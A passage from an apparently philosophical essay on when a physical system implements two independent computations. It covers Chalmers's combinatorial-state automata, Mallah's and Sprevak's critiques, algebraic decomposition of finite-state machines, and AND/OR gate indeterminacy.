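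The mapping also still works if someone interferes with the notebooks. If someone replaces the right notebook's "10" with "00", both notebooks contain "1000" a second later. We can tell from this string which two values preceded it, and so assign it the values that the rule requires. Each bit has its own notebook, every combination of notebooks leads to the right successor, and the same copying would "implement" any other rule for two bits. Two pairs of notebooks, with copying only within each pair, would implement any two such machines side by side and meet all three parts of the definition of independence.

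The cost is storage. With n parts, each part's contents become n times longer at every step. If each starts with one symbol, it has to hold the following number:

| Steps | 2 parts | 3 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 10²⁰⁰ |

Chalmers argues that any false implementation of this sort must grow in this way. To mimic an arbitrary rule blindly, each part must have a distinct state for every state the whole system might just have been in. If each of n parts has k possible states now, each will need kⁿ states at the next step and k^(n²) at the one after. A system that mimicked a brain this way would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity.

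Chalmers concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex CSA has the right kind of causal structure. One could also accept the remaining cases, arguing that a system so enormous really does contain every computation, as Borges's Library of Babel contains every book. Chalmers considers this but thinks that the copying system should not count, and that his definition is therefore imperfect. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition of the machine, but leaves open how to define "uniform".

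It seems inadequate to reply that such a system is physically implausible. A definition ought to get imaginary cases right, and the number of symbols needed also grows slowly at first. Ten seconds of the two-lamp counter need only 1,024 symbols in each notebook, which a very cheap chip can hold.

Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives a much more ordinary counterexample. Weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams each have their own spot on a kitchen scale, and the presence of a weight stands for 1 and its absence for 0. The pointer then shows a number from 0 to 7. If we map the positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 to "prime" and the others to "not prime", the scale tests primality for every combination of weights, with a separate region for each bit and another for the answer. We may even reverse the meaning of presence and absence for some of the weights. With eight weights and a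 suitable reversal, an empty scale "computes" that seventeen is prime. Nothing here grows, because the computation has only one step, but the mapping alone distinguishes the primes from the other numbers.

### Sprevak's criticisms

The scale example shows that requiring separate regions allows too many implementations. Sprevak argues that the requirement also rules out too many, as part of a wider case against the account.

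Chalmers holds that other kinds of machine can be translated into combinatorial-state automata (CSAs), so that one definition of implementation covers them all. A Turing machine, for example, has a head that follows instructions and a tape that stores data, and the translation turns both into entries on a single long list. Sprevak's first objection is that this loses features that computer scientists care about. The list doesn't distinguish data from control. It also allows any entry to affect any other in one step, whereas a head at square 1 has to pass over every square in between to read square 15,000. We could add markings to the list to restore these features, but markings that suit a Turing machine would be wrong for a quantum computer or for the models of vision and movement that cognitive scientists use. This is a good objection to the view that CSAs capture the method by which a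 system computes. It is weaker against a claim of independence, because two groups of entries can be independent whatever else the list leaves out.

Sprevak next objects that nobody has explained what the mapping itself is. If the pairing of physical states with abstract ones depends on minds, then computation can't explain minds in non-mental terms. If the pairing is a relation that requires both to exist, then abstract machines must exist, which many philosophers deny. One could answer that measurement raises the same puzzle, since it also pairs physical quantities with numbers. Sprevak replies that Chalmers excludes representation from his account because it is obscure, so he shouldn't accept obscurity here. Whatever the answer, the problem applies to one computation as much as to two.

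The most relevant criticism is that the account fails to block triviality arguments, because separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for implementing a CSA. Sprevak gives several examples to show that they aren't necessary. A machine could store different substates in radio waves of different frequencies that fill the same space. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, so different bits passed through the same mercury at different times. Ordinary computers also move data around their memory during a run and track it with pointers, so two variables can swap places without disturbing the program. Chalmers had noticed this last case and suggested a two-stage definition, in which the hardware implements a CSA that includes the pointers, and that CSA bears a purely mathematical relation to the program.

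Sprevak applies Putnam's construction to each part of a rock to show that separate regions aren't sufficient. We could label the states of the left half 0, 1, 0, 1 and those of the right half 0, 0, 1, 1, and treat whatever happens at the border as a signal from one half to the other. The rock then goes through the states of the two-lamp counter. He adds that the construction is not hard to extend to counterfactual cases. That seems too quick, because this step is what makes the notebooks grow, and nothing guarantees that the border of a rock carries enough information. But the notebooks and the scale still establish that separate regions aren't sufficient.

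Sprevak nonetheless thinks that Chalmers was right to require independent parts, and that the difficulty is saying what "independent" means without appealing to anyone's interests. He prefers to appeal to what the parts represent.

### Independence as a limit on information

Mallah tries to define independence without mentioning location or meaning. In the simplest form of his test, a substate is independent of the others if someone who knew all the physical variables that fix the others still could not tell its value at that moment. His version of the CSA also lets the substates form a grid or some other arrangement, which then counts as part of the machine's specification.

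The two lamps pass the test, because someone who finds the left lamp dark can't tell whether the right one is lit. The box has one state in which it is and one in which it isn't. The notebooks fail, because after the first second each contains a copy of the other, so anyone who reads the left notebook can work out the value of R. The test has to take the system's dynamics into account, because if the right notebook could contain anything at all, reading the left one would reveal nothing about it.

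This test compares substates at the same moment, so it cannot exclude the scale if the second step of the supposed computation contains only the pointer, since there is then no other substate for the pointer to reveal. In the later paper Mallah therefore adds that the physical state behind a substate must not reveal which earlier values produced it, except where the substate's own value already does. The system must physically discard the information that the computation discards. The scale breaks this rule because the pointer shows exactly which weights are present. A real prime-tester that lights a lamp for "prime" normally satisfies it, because the lamp keeps no trace of whether the number was 5 or 7.

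The output voltage of a real logic gate may vary slightly with the inputs, even when the gate gives 0 each time. To allow for this, Mallah suggests sorting the physical values into non-overlapping ranges and treating each range as a single value. A computer that has just copied one bit into another would fail the comparison between substates at the same moment, because each bit can now be inferred from the other. The exception for what can already be inferred from a substate's own value should presumably apply there too.

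### One lit cell on a grid

As it stands, the test also rejects any two substates that depend on the same set of physical variables. Mallah thinks some of these should count as independent, and gives the example of a grid of bits.

Suppose the grid has three columns and three rows. Write b(i, j) for the bit in column i and row j, and let exactly one of the nine bits be 1 at any time. We define two numbers:

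I = the sum of i × b(i, j) over all the cells,
J = the sum of j × b(i, j) over all the cells.

Only the lit cell's term is nonzero, so I is that cell's column number and J is its row number. Both are functions of all nine bits.

To separate them, Mallah uses the labels i and j that the cells already have. If we swap the contents of rows 1 and 3, the lit cell moves to column 2 and row 1, so J changes from 3 to 1 but I is still 2. Swapping rows can never change I, and the same is true of swapping columns and J. In his terms, I inherits the column label and J inherits the row label. Someone who knows the contents of the grid but not the order of the rows can tell that the lit cell is in column 2 but not which row it is in, so they know I but not J. The reverse holds for someone who doesn't know the order of the columns, so I and J are independent.

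In general, to test whether a substate is independent, we suppose that we know the variables that determine the other substates, but only up to a reshuffling of the labels that the tested substate inherits. The tested substate is independent if this limited knowledge still determines the others but doesn't reveal the tested one.

The rule's result depends on how the bits are labeled. If the nine bits had a single label k, running from 1 to 9, Mallah would deny that they contain two independent numbers. We could still map them to the pair (I, J), but only as one composite substate, which he regards as a different computation.

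Mallah allows a substate to use only labels that derive from the underlying system, because free re-indexing would bring back everything that the CSA was designed to exclude. His example is a long chain of bits, only one of which is 1. At each step the 1 moves to the next place. If we could re-index the places freely, we could label the first four (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The place of the 1 would then have two coordinates, which would go through the states of the two-lamp counter. As with the grid, each coordinate would inherit its own label, so the two would count as independent bits. With N labels for each place we would get N bits, and by choosing the labels we could give those bits any digital dynamics, even though the chain is only a clock.

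### Two computations in the same cells

The grid can also run two independent computations. Suppose that every second the light moves one column to the right, going from column 3 back to column 1, and also moves up one row until it reaches row 3, then stays in that row. The column is a three-state counter and the row is a kind of latch. Free setting holds because each of the nine pairs of states has a cell, and separate evolution holds because each coordinate's next value depends only on its own last value. There are no inputs to test. No cell belongs to one machine rather than the other, so two independent computations do not need separate locations.

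Separate physical bases aren't sufficient for two independent computations either. The two lamps are in different places, but the left one controls the right one. The pairs of notebooks are a worse case. They satisfy the definition of independence and have separate locations, but the person who reads them does all the computing.

It is also easy to misapply a condition about separate parts by checking each computation on its own. Shagrir points out that a machine built from his three-level gates satisfies Chalmers's conditions under both labellings. Each gate has its own place, so each of the two automata has properly separated parts, even though they share every gate. But the conditions apply only within each automaton, not to the relation between the two. If we list the parts of both automata together, they fail the test. A wire at more than 5 volts reads as 1 under both labellings, so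 the automaton that computes AND can't have a 1 there while the other has a 0. On the grid, by contrast, the column and the row pass the test when listed together.

### A privileged description

The drawback of Mallah's repair is that it requires every physical system to have one correct set of labels. He chooses the positions and velocities of the particles for classical mechanics, and positions again for quantum mechanics. But quantum mechanics allows many other descriptions of the same state. One of them, based on energy, describes any finite system as a collection of quantities that oscillate at fixed rates. Mallah rejects this description because it contains little real information about what the system does. That is a sensible reason to avoid it when describing a computer, but it doesn't show that positions are the physically correct labels.

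This requirement has odd results. Suppose a light repeatedly visits six lamps in a fixed order. The system has two independent coordinates if the lamps stand in a rectangle and the light moves diagonally, but only one if they stand in a line. A counter with six states describes both arrangements equally well. Mallah concedes that this difference may seem odd, but defends it as an extension of the sensible refusal to treat one variable as two. The requirement is also in some tension with his later objection to Chalmers's regions, that a definition of computation shouldn't rest on a physical property like location. His own rule is more abstract, because it would work with any kind of label, but when he applies it to the physical world, the labels he uses are mostly positions.

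Using positions might be justified because forces depend on them. Objects mostly affect what is near them, so describing a system by the positions of its parts makes it easy to see which parts interact. But then the pattern of interaction justifies the labels, and a system's wiring may follow a quite different pattern from its layout. Mallah accepts this in the later paper. For example, the switches in the heap from his reply to Maudlin may take their labels from the grid that their wiring follows. He calls this transference. It makes the account more plausible, since hardly any transistor in a computer is where a diagram of the program would put it. But it could also admit trivial systems of the kind that the chain of bits had ruled out, and Mallah says only that we must check that it doesn't.

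If interactions can justify labels, they may also favor a different set of variables from the one we started with. Mallah gives equations for two particles joined by something like a spring, with positions X₁ and X₂:

X₁″ = k(X₂ − X₁),
X₂″ = k(X₁ − X₂),

where the two marks stand for acceleration. Neither particle moves independently of the other. But let S be the sum of the two positions and D the difference X₁ − X₂. Adding the equations gives S″ = 0, and subtracting them gives D″ = −2kD. The sum moves at a constant speed whatever the difference does, and the difference oscillates whatever the sum does. Someone can change the motion of S alone by pushing both particles equally in the same direction, or that of D alone by pushing them equally in opposite directions.

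Mallah's test rejects S and D because both depend on both particles, and the two positions together determine both values. Ignoring which particle is which doesn't help, since the positions still determine the size of D. The test accepts X₁ and X₂ as separate substates, although they constantly affect each other. S and D are clearly better descriptions of two independent processes, and the system's own dynamics single them out.

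## When a machine's own dynamics split it into two

For finite-state machines, the idea that a system's own dynamics can single out its independent parts leads to a theorem. Juris Hartmanis worked on the problem in the early 1960s, when engineers wanted to know whether they could build one large machine as two smaller ones. He and Richard Stearns collected the theory in *Algebraic structure theory of sequential machines* (1966). Their test for whether a machine can be split this way needs only its states and transition rule.

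### Groupings that the rule respects

A partition sorts the states into blocks, with each state in exactly one block. The rule respects a partition if it meets this condition:

whenever p and q are in the same block, then for every input, the states that follow p and q are also in one block.

The current block and the input then determine the next block. The rule of the two-lamp box respects grouping by the left lamp but not by the number of lit lamps. Every rule respects two trivial partitions, one that gives each state its own block and one that puts all the states in a single block.

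In *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata*, Gaži and Rovan (2007) restate the theorem roughly as follows: a machine has a nontrivial parallel decomposition if and only if its rule respects two nontrivial partitions such that no two states share a block in both. "Nontrivial" means that each of the two smaller machines has fewer states than the original. Both receive the same inputs.

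To see why two such partitions are enough, we can turn each one into a machine whose states are its blocks. To find the next block, we apply the rule to any state in the current block and take the block that contains the result. The choice of state doesn't matter, because the rule respects the partition. We then run the two machines side by side. If each starts in the block that contains the original machine's state, each will always be in the block that contains the original machine's current state, and the two blocks together identify that state.

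For the other direction, suppose two smaller machines together reproduce the original, so that each original state has its own pair (a, b). The states can be grouped by a or by b. The next a depends only on the current a and the input, and likewise for b, so the rule respects both groupings. No two states agree on both a and b, since each has its own pair. Neither grouping is trivial, because both machines are smaller than the original. If all the a's were different, the first machine would need as many states as the original, and if they were all the same, the second machine would need that many, because only b would distinguish the states.

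This still isn't quite independence, because some pairs of blocks may have no state in common. For example, the states of a counter that runs from 0 to 11 and then restarts can be grouped by their remainder after division by 4 or by 6. In either grouping, the current block determines the next, and the two remainders together identify the number. But both remainders are odd when the number is odd and even when it is even, so a remainder of 1 after division by 4 never occurs with a remainder of 2 after division by 6. Only 12 of the 24 pairs have a state, so the two remainders can't be set freely. *Decompositions of Finite Automata* (Yoeli, 1963) adds the condition needed for an exact match, that the numbers of blocks in the two groupings must multiply to the number of states. Grouping by remainders after division by 4 and by 3 meets this condition, since 4 × 3 = 12.

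### Sixty ways to write six states

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, calls a set of nontrivial partitions a factorisation if choosing one block from each partition always leaves exactly one state common to all the chosen blocks. A factorisation thus represents each state as a list of components, and every combination of components corresponds to a state. It does not describe how the states change. Garrabrant notes in a talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, that within each partition of a factorisation, all the blocks must be the same size. A set with a prime number of states, such as seven, therefore has only the trivial factorisation, in which the whole state is the single component.

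With six states, one component must have two values and the other three. There are 10 ways to divide six states into two blocks of three, and for each of these, 6 ways to match the members of one block with the members of the other. That makes 60 factorisations if we ignore what the values are called. (Garrabrant's own count is 61, because it includes the trivial one.)

Suppose that the six states belong to a counter that goes from 0 to 5 and starts again. The counter's rule respects both components in only one of the 60:

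| State of the counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To see why, suppose that a block contains two states d steps apart. The rule keeps states in the same block together, so after d steps, when the first has reached the second's original position, the state d steps beyond it must also be in the block. Repeating this argument shows that the block contains all six states if d is 1, and all the even or all the odd states if d is 2. If d is 3, the argument adds no states to the original two. A block with gaps of both 2 and 3 would also have a gap of 1, so it would contain all six states. The only possible division into two blocks is therefore odd and even, and the only possible division into three is {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}.

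The six-state counter is therefore a two-state counter and a three-state counter running side by side. Each of the six possible pairs of remainders corresponds to a state, neither remainder's next value depends on the other remainder, and there are no inputs to test, so the counter meets the definition of two independent computations.

A counter with four states doesn't split in this way. There are three partitions of its states into two pairs, and any two of them make a factorisation into two bits. The rule respects only the division into odd and even, so at least one bit always needs the other:

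| First bit | Second bit | What each needs in order to change correctly |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} or {1, 3} | {0, 1} or {2, 3} | the first needs only itself, the second needs both |
| {0, 2} or {1, 3} | {0, 3} or {1, 2} | the first needs only itself, the second needs both |
| {0, 1} or {2, 3} | {0, 3} or {1, 2} | each needs only the other |

The top row shows the box with two lamps. The theorem also implies that no other choice of bits would turn the same counter into two independent computations.

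A system that never changes, like Chalmers's dial, is at the other extreme. Its rule is compatible with every partition, so a dial with six positions splits in all 60 ways, and its dynamics give no reason to prefer any of them. The number of factorisations also grows quickly with the number of states. Four lamps have sixteen states between them, and according to Garrabrant, a set of that size has 181,880,899,201 factorisations.

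### What orthogonality adds

Garrabrant also gives a test for properties that are not themselves components. The history of a property is the smallest set of components needed to work it out, and two properties are orthogonal if their histories share no components. Garrabrant proves that two properties are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that treats the components as independent.

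The twelve-state counter can be split into two components, the remainders after division by 4 and by 3. The remainder after division by 6 depends on both components, so it isn't orthogonal to the remainder after division by 4. Testing for orthogonality therefore detects the same overlap that prevented these two remainders from being set freely.

But orthogonality is relative to a factorisation. In a system with states 0, 1, 2 and 3, "odd or even" and "{0, 1} or {2, 3}" are orthogonal if we treat them as the system's two bits. If we instead treat "odd or even" and "{0, 3} or {1, 2}" as the bits, "{0, 1} or {2, 3}" depends on both and is orthogonal to neither. So we can't use orthogonality to choose the factorisation.

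We can, however, use histories to restate separate evolution. A component's next value is a property of the present state, so it has a history, and this history must not include any other component. It isn't enough for the two next values to be orthogonal. In the bottom row of the table, each bit's next value has only the other bit in its history, so the next values are orthogonal even though the bits don't evolve separately.

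### One-way dependence and separate inputs

In the other two rows, the machines form a cascade. The first machine runs by itself, and the second receives the first one's state along with the input. Yoeli shows that a single respected partition is enough for a cascade. The first machine's states are the partition's blocks, and the second machine needs only as many states as the largest block contains.

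Of the 60 ways to write the six-state counter as two components, one is parallel, eight are cascades, and in the other 51 each component's next state depends on the other's current state. One of the cascades records the remainder after division by 3 and whether the counter is in its first half (0, 1, 2) or its second (3, 4, 5). The half changes only when the remainder is 2, much as the tens digit of an odometer changes only when the units digit is 9.

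Cascades are too common to be evidence of independence. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes's *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (1965) laid the basis for a prime decomposition theorem, by which every finite-state machine can be broken down into a cascade of elementary machines, with signals running in one direction only. In a cascade, resetting the second machine would not affect the first, but resetting the first might affect the second.

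Inputs raise a separate problem, because in the theorem both machines receive every input. Suppose that the six-state counter moves one step whenever someone presses a button. It still splits into the same two counters, but every press advances both, so the condition of separate inputs fails. We could replace the button with two, one that moves the six-state counter three steps and one that moves it four. The first changes only the remainder after division by 2, and the second changes only the remainder after division by 3, so each of the two smaller counters has its own button. Pressing both buttons, in either order, moves the six-state counter seven steps, which has the same effect as moving it one step.

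Keller (1972), in *On the Decomposition of Asynchronous Systems*, studies this stricter case, in which each input affects only one of the two machines. Some of his systems cannot accept certain inputs in certain states, and two of his three conditions deal with that. If every input is always available, only the third condition matters, which is that an input to one machine and an input to the other must lead to the same state in either order. But his definition of decomposition allows two different states to have the same pair of component states, so his condition must be combined with Hartmanis and Stearns's. On its own, it would treat two buttons that each advance the same four-state counter by one step as inputs to separate machines, because the order of the presses doesn't matter.

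### Mappings that change with time

Everything so far assumes that a state of the counter means the same thing at every moment. Mallah allows the mapping to depend on time, and without further limits this undoes the result for the four-state counter. Let each state stand for two bits, and let the meanings change every second:

| Counter shows | At the start | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
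|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 01 | 11 | 11 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 3 | 11 | 01 | 01 | 11 |

A counter that starts at 0 now reads 00, 11, 00, 11, and one that starts at 1 reads 01, 10, 01, 10. Both bits change every second whichever of the four states the counter starts in, so the counterfactual condition holds. All four pairs occur and neither bit depends on the other, so the counter now has a parallel decomposition, which it lacked before. We could use the same method to give the counter any rule that never takes two different states to the same state.

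Banning such mappings would be too strict, because programs move their data around and, as Mallah notes in his later paper, a computer's hardware may change over time. It is better to treat whatever we use to choose the mapping as part of the machine, as Chalmers did with pointers. In the table, this is the observer's watch. The counter and a four-second watch together have sixteen states, and the rule for this larger machine does respect the two bits. The bits belong to the larger machine, though, and the counter by itself still doesn't split.

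A related weakness is that the theorem takes the machine's states as given. In the worked example, the clock and dial that ran an alternator and a latch had eight physical states, but the two machines distinguish only four pairs, so they aren't a decomposition of the eight-state system. If we first merge the physical states that stand for the same pair, however, we get a four-state machine that splits exactly into the alternator and the latch. We can't reject merging in general, because we also merge many filament temperatures when we call a lamp "lit". Ruling out the clock and dial therefore takes a condition from outside the algebra, such as Chalmers's requirement of separate regions or a limit on how complicated the grouping may be.

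### One wheel with two counters

Suppose the six-state counter is a single wheel with six notches that turns one notch a second. According to the algebra, it runs two independent counters. Mallah, however, would count the two remainders as a single composite substate, because the wheel has only one position.

He has good reason to refuse to split one variable into several. Consider a device with a knob that has eight positions, 0 to 7, and a lamp that comes on a moment later if the knob is at 4 or above. We can describe the knob's position as three bits, with positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 standing for the binary numerals for 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the other positions for 0, 1, 4 and 6. The lamp then comes on exactly when the three bits encode a prime number, although the device only compares the knob's position with a threshold and the link to primes comes from our choice of mapping. The algebraic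 test can't rule this mapping out because the knob stays wherever someone puts it and so, like a dial, respects all 840 ways of writing eight states as three bits.

Unlike the knob, the wheel moves by itself, and its motion rules out 59 of the 60 descriptions. We also can't get whatever computation we like from a wheel, as Mallah feared we could from his chain of bits. If the mapping stays fixed and the rule respects it, a cyclic counter yields only smaller cyclic counters. A counter with 210 states splits into four, with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, and none of these could be a latch or a prime-tester. The algebraic verdict therefore seems better supported for the wheel, and it has the advantage of not depending on whether the states form a line or a rectangle.

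The algebra leaves out how the wheel is built. Two separate wheels, one with two notches and one with three, would have the same state diagram as the single wheel with six. If a pebble jams one of the separate wheels, the other keeps turning, but a pebble in the single wheel stops both counters. The definition of independence doesn't cover this difference, because it concerns what happens when someone changes a counter's state, and a pebble changes the rule that updates the state.

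Mallah allows a clock that only advances to count as a one-bit oscillator, although nothing in it swings back and forth. He adds that the bit can serve as an input to a further, nontrivial computation only if something about the system's dynamics really does oscillate. This also bears on the wheel. We could fit it with one lever that rises at every odd notch and another that rises at notches 0 and 3. Each lever would then follow one of the two counters and could drive its own device. The two counters are just as independent on a bare wheel, but no part of the mechanism responds to one without the other.

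## One device that computes two functions under two readings

The two counters on the wheel came from two ways of grouping its notches. The best-known example of one device that computes two functions is simpler, because the grouping stays the same and only the labels change. The device is a logic gate, a small circuit that engineers use to build computers. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

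Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate that works with two ranges of voltage, low (0.2–0.7 volts) and high (1.0–1.5 volts):

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

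The fourth column is AND and the fifth is OR. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950. Philosophers now call this computational indeterminacy. *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) defines it as a case where a system potentially computes several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which one it actually computes.

### Swapping 0 and 1

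Anyone who has the AND column can write out the OR column without looking at the gate again, by changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. In symbols,

OR(x, y) = 1 − AND(1 − x, 1 − y).

Logicians call two functions related in this way duals. Here they describe the same behaviour of the gate in two ways. As with the relabelled lamps, each reading fixes the other, so free setting fails. Separate inputs also fails, because changing an input to the AND always changes the same input to the OR.

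The two descriptions can look quite different in a larger device. Shagrir borrows from the philosopher Ned Block a circuit that adds two binary digits. An AND gate supplies the left-hand digit of the sum, and an XOR gate, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, supplies the right-hand digit. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, the same circuit computes a + b + 1 instead of a + b, without performing any extra addition. Swapping turns each input x into 1 − x and each two-digit output n into 3 − n, so the result is 3 − ((1 − a) + (1 − b)) = a + b + 1.

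Some functions are their own duals, so swapping the labels leaves them unchanged. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is one example, and a majority vote among three inputs is another. But such functions are rare. Fresco and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen function of n inputs is its own dual with probability 1/2^(2^(n−1)), which is a quarter for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five. The ambiguity therefore doesn't go away as devices take more inputs.

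We get more readings if we label each wire separately. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) describes a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. There are eight ways to label them, and each makes the device compute a different function. But any one of the eight readings is enough to work out the other seven.

### A gate with three levels

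Shagrir has a harder example, in which a voltage's value under one reading does not always determine its value under the other. His gate distinguishes low, middle and high voltages. Two high inputs give a high output, two low inputs give a low one, and every other combination gives a middle one. A strict reading counts only high voltages as 1, while a loose reading also counts middle voltages as 1.

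| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle | low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
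| low | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate computes AND under the strict reading and OR under the loose one in all nine rows. The readings differ, because a wire that is 0 under the strict reading may be 0 or 1 under the loose one. The gate also meets the condition of separate evolution, since the strict output depends only on the strict inputs and the loose output only on the loose inputs.

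It fails free setting, though, because no voltage makes a wire 1 on the strict reading and 0 on the loose one. The inputs are only partly separate for the same reason. We can change a wire's loose value while its strict value is 0, but not while its strict value is 1.

We can also measure how much information the two readings share. If the three levels are equally likely, each reading carries about 0.918 bit, and the voltage level carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The two readings together identify the level, so they share 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bit. For the two-level gate with swapped labels, the two readings share a full bit if high and low are equally likely.

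Sharing little information doesn't make the two readings independent, though. If the inputs vary independently and each level is equally likely, the output is middle in seven of the nine rows, and the two readings of the output share only about 0.02 bit, but the missing pair is still impossible. The shared information falls to zero only if the output is never high or never low, and then one of the readings never changes.

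Shagrir argues that engineers could build whole computers from gates like this, and that each would implement two automata with the same number of gates. For example, he pairs the gate in the table with another that is XOR under the strict reading and OR under the loose one. Together they form an adder under the strict reading and two OR gates under the loose one.

The missing pair limits what the two automata can be. Suppose a gate is NOT under the strict reading. Low and middle inputs both count as 0, so both must give a high output. The loose reading counts middle and high inputs as 1, so a high input must give the same loose output as a middle one, which is 1. Therefore, where the strict automaton has a NOT gate, the loose one has a gate that always outputs 1. An example in Shagrir's earlier *Computation, implementation, cognition* has the same problem. Shagrir presents a gate as XOR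 under the strict reading and NAND (AND with its output reversed) under the loose one. But two middle inputs give a middle output, which the loose reading counts as 1, while NAND requires 0.

Using different thresholds on different wires would loosen this restriction, but Shagrir rules that out for his own examples. A better remedy is to add a fourth voltage level for the missing pair. Each wire can then carry any pair of bits, and we can design a gate that applies AND to the strict bits and OR to the loose ones in all sixteen rows. This gate meets the conditions of free setting, separate evolution and separate inputs, so it runs two independent computations on the same wires, much as the row and the column share the cells of Mallah's grid. Shagrir allows for gates with more than three levels, so his general claim still holds, but adding a level changes the device as well as how we read it.

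### Grouping and interpretation

The two-level and three-level gates illustrate a distinction that Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir draw in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. Functional indeterminacy is about which physical states to group together, such as whether a middle voltage belongs with high or with low. Interpretative indeterminacy is about what the groups stand for, such as whether high means 1 or 0.

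We can't always tell from the pair of functions whether the two readings differ by regrouping or by swapping labels. AND and OR can come from either. XOR and OR are not duals, so a gate that computes both must do so through regrouping.

Interpretative indeterminacy also affects arithmetic. If we replace every number x on an adding machine's dials with 2ˣ, the machine multiplies. Where it used to show 2 + 3 = 5, it now shows 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules work on this principle, since the user adds two lengths on logarithmic scales and reads off a product. Papayannopoulos and colleagues also describe a gate that has both kinds of indeterminacy. Its output voltage is the product of its input voltages, so at fine grain it multiplies, or adds if the voltages stand for their logarithms. If we sort the same voltages into high and low, it computes AND if high means 1, or OR if low means 1.

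A new interpretation can never produce a second computation that we could set freely, because it pairs each old label with one new label. A new grouping might produce one, though not in every device. The three-level gate falls one pair short of independence, but grouping the six-notch wheel's positions by twos and by threes gives two counters that meet the whole definition.

### What decides between the readings

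Shagrir thinks that a device can implement both AND and OR, but that what it computes depends on what its states represent. Suppose the three-level gate is part of a sensor. If low represents apples, and middle and high both represent oranges, the gate computes OR. If only high represents oranges, it computes AND. On his view, replacing the apples with pears would not change the computation, because the levels would still be grouped the same way.

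Gualtiero Piccinini agrees that something outside the gate determines which function it computes, but he denies that it has to be meaning. He looks to the wider mechanism, such as a computer's keyboard and display or an animal's muscles, and to its function. If the gate controls an arm, and the arm moves only when the output is high, the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies that a middle output might produce a medium movement. We would then have to decide whether a medium movement counts as a movement, so the same ambiguity would arise for the arm. Considering what the arm reaches might not resolve it either, because a medium movement might reach small apples.

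Shagrir and Frances Egan have debated a simpler case with only two voltage levels. In Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a gate connects two touch sensors to an arm and gives a high output if at least one input is high. In one arrangement, a touch produces a high voltage and the arm moves if either sensor is touched, so we explain the movement by OR. In the other, a touch produces a low voltage and the arm moves only if both sensors are touched, so we explain it by AND. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the difference is causal. Once we know how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives, what they represent explains nothing further. That seems right for this example, because anyone who traces the wires can predict when the arm will move.

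In Shagrir's strongest case, middle and high outputs both represent oranges, but only a high output moves the arm. OR then explains how the device tells oranges from apples, and AND explains when the arm moves. Shagrir argues that scientists who want to explain the sorting would say that the device computes OR. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that AND is the wrong description of how the device controls the arm. Both thresholds have effects, but they don't give us two independent computations, because the arm can never move in response to an apple.

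Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, holds instead that a gate's pattern of voltages is enough to identify its computation, without any logical labels. A gate that gives a high output only for two high inputs is different from one that gives a low output only for two low inputs, and we can tell them apart without deciding which is AND. On this view, Shagrir's three-level gate performs one computation with three kinds of digit, and people can use it as an AND gate or an OR gate.

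Dewhurst acknowledges that, on this view, an adder built from three-level gates is not computationally equivalent to one built from two-level gates, even if people use both to do the same sums. Since no two machines are physically identical, perhaps no two ever compute the same thing. He suggests letting experts decide which physical differences matter, but admits that he isn't sure how best to respond. Fresco and colleagues add that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one could not compute the same function. According to Shagrir, Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this last problem by replacing the voltages with neutral letters, so that any device with the same pattern of A's, B's and C's counts as equivalent. Two-level and three-level gates would still not be computationally equivalent.

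A device with a single basic description can still run two computations. The four-level gate has a single table of sixteen rows, but it splits into an AND and an OR that don't affect each other. To find out whether a device runs two computations, we have to check whether its basic description divides in this way.

Curtis-Trudel holds that a system performs several computations only relative to different labelling schemes, and that once we fix a scheme it performs exactly one. Fresco and colleagues are content to leave open which computation many devices perform, and think the ambiguity may even be useful.

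### One neuron that adds or multiplies

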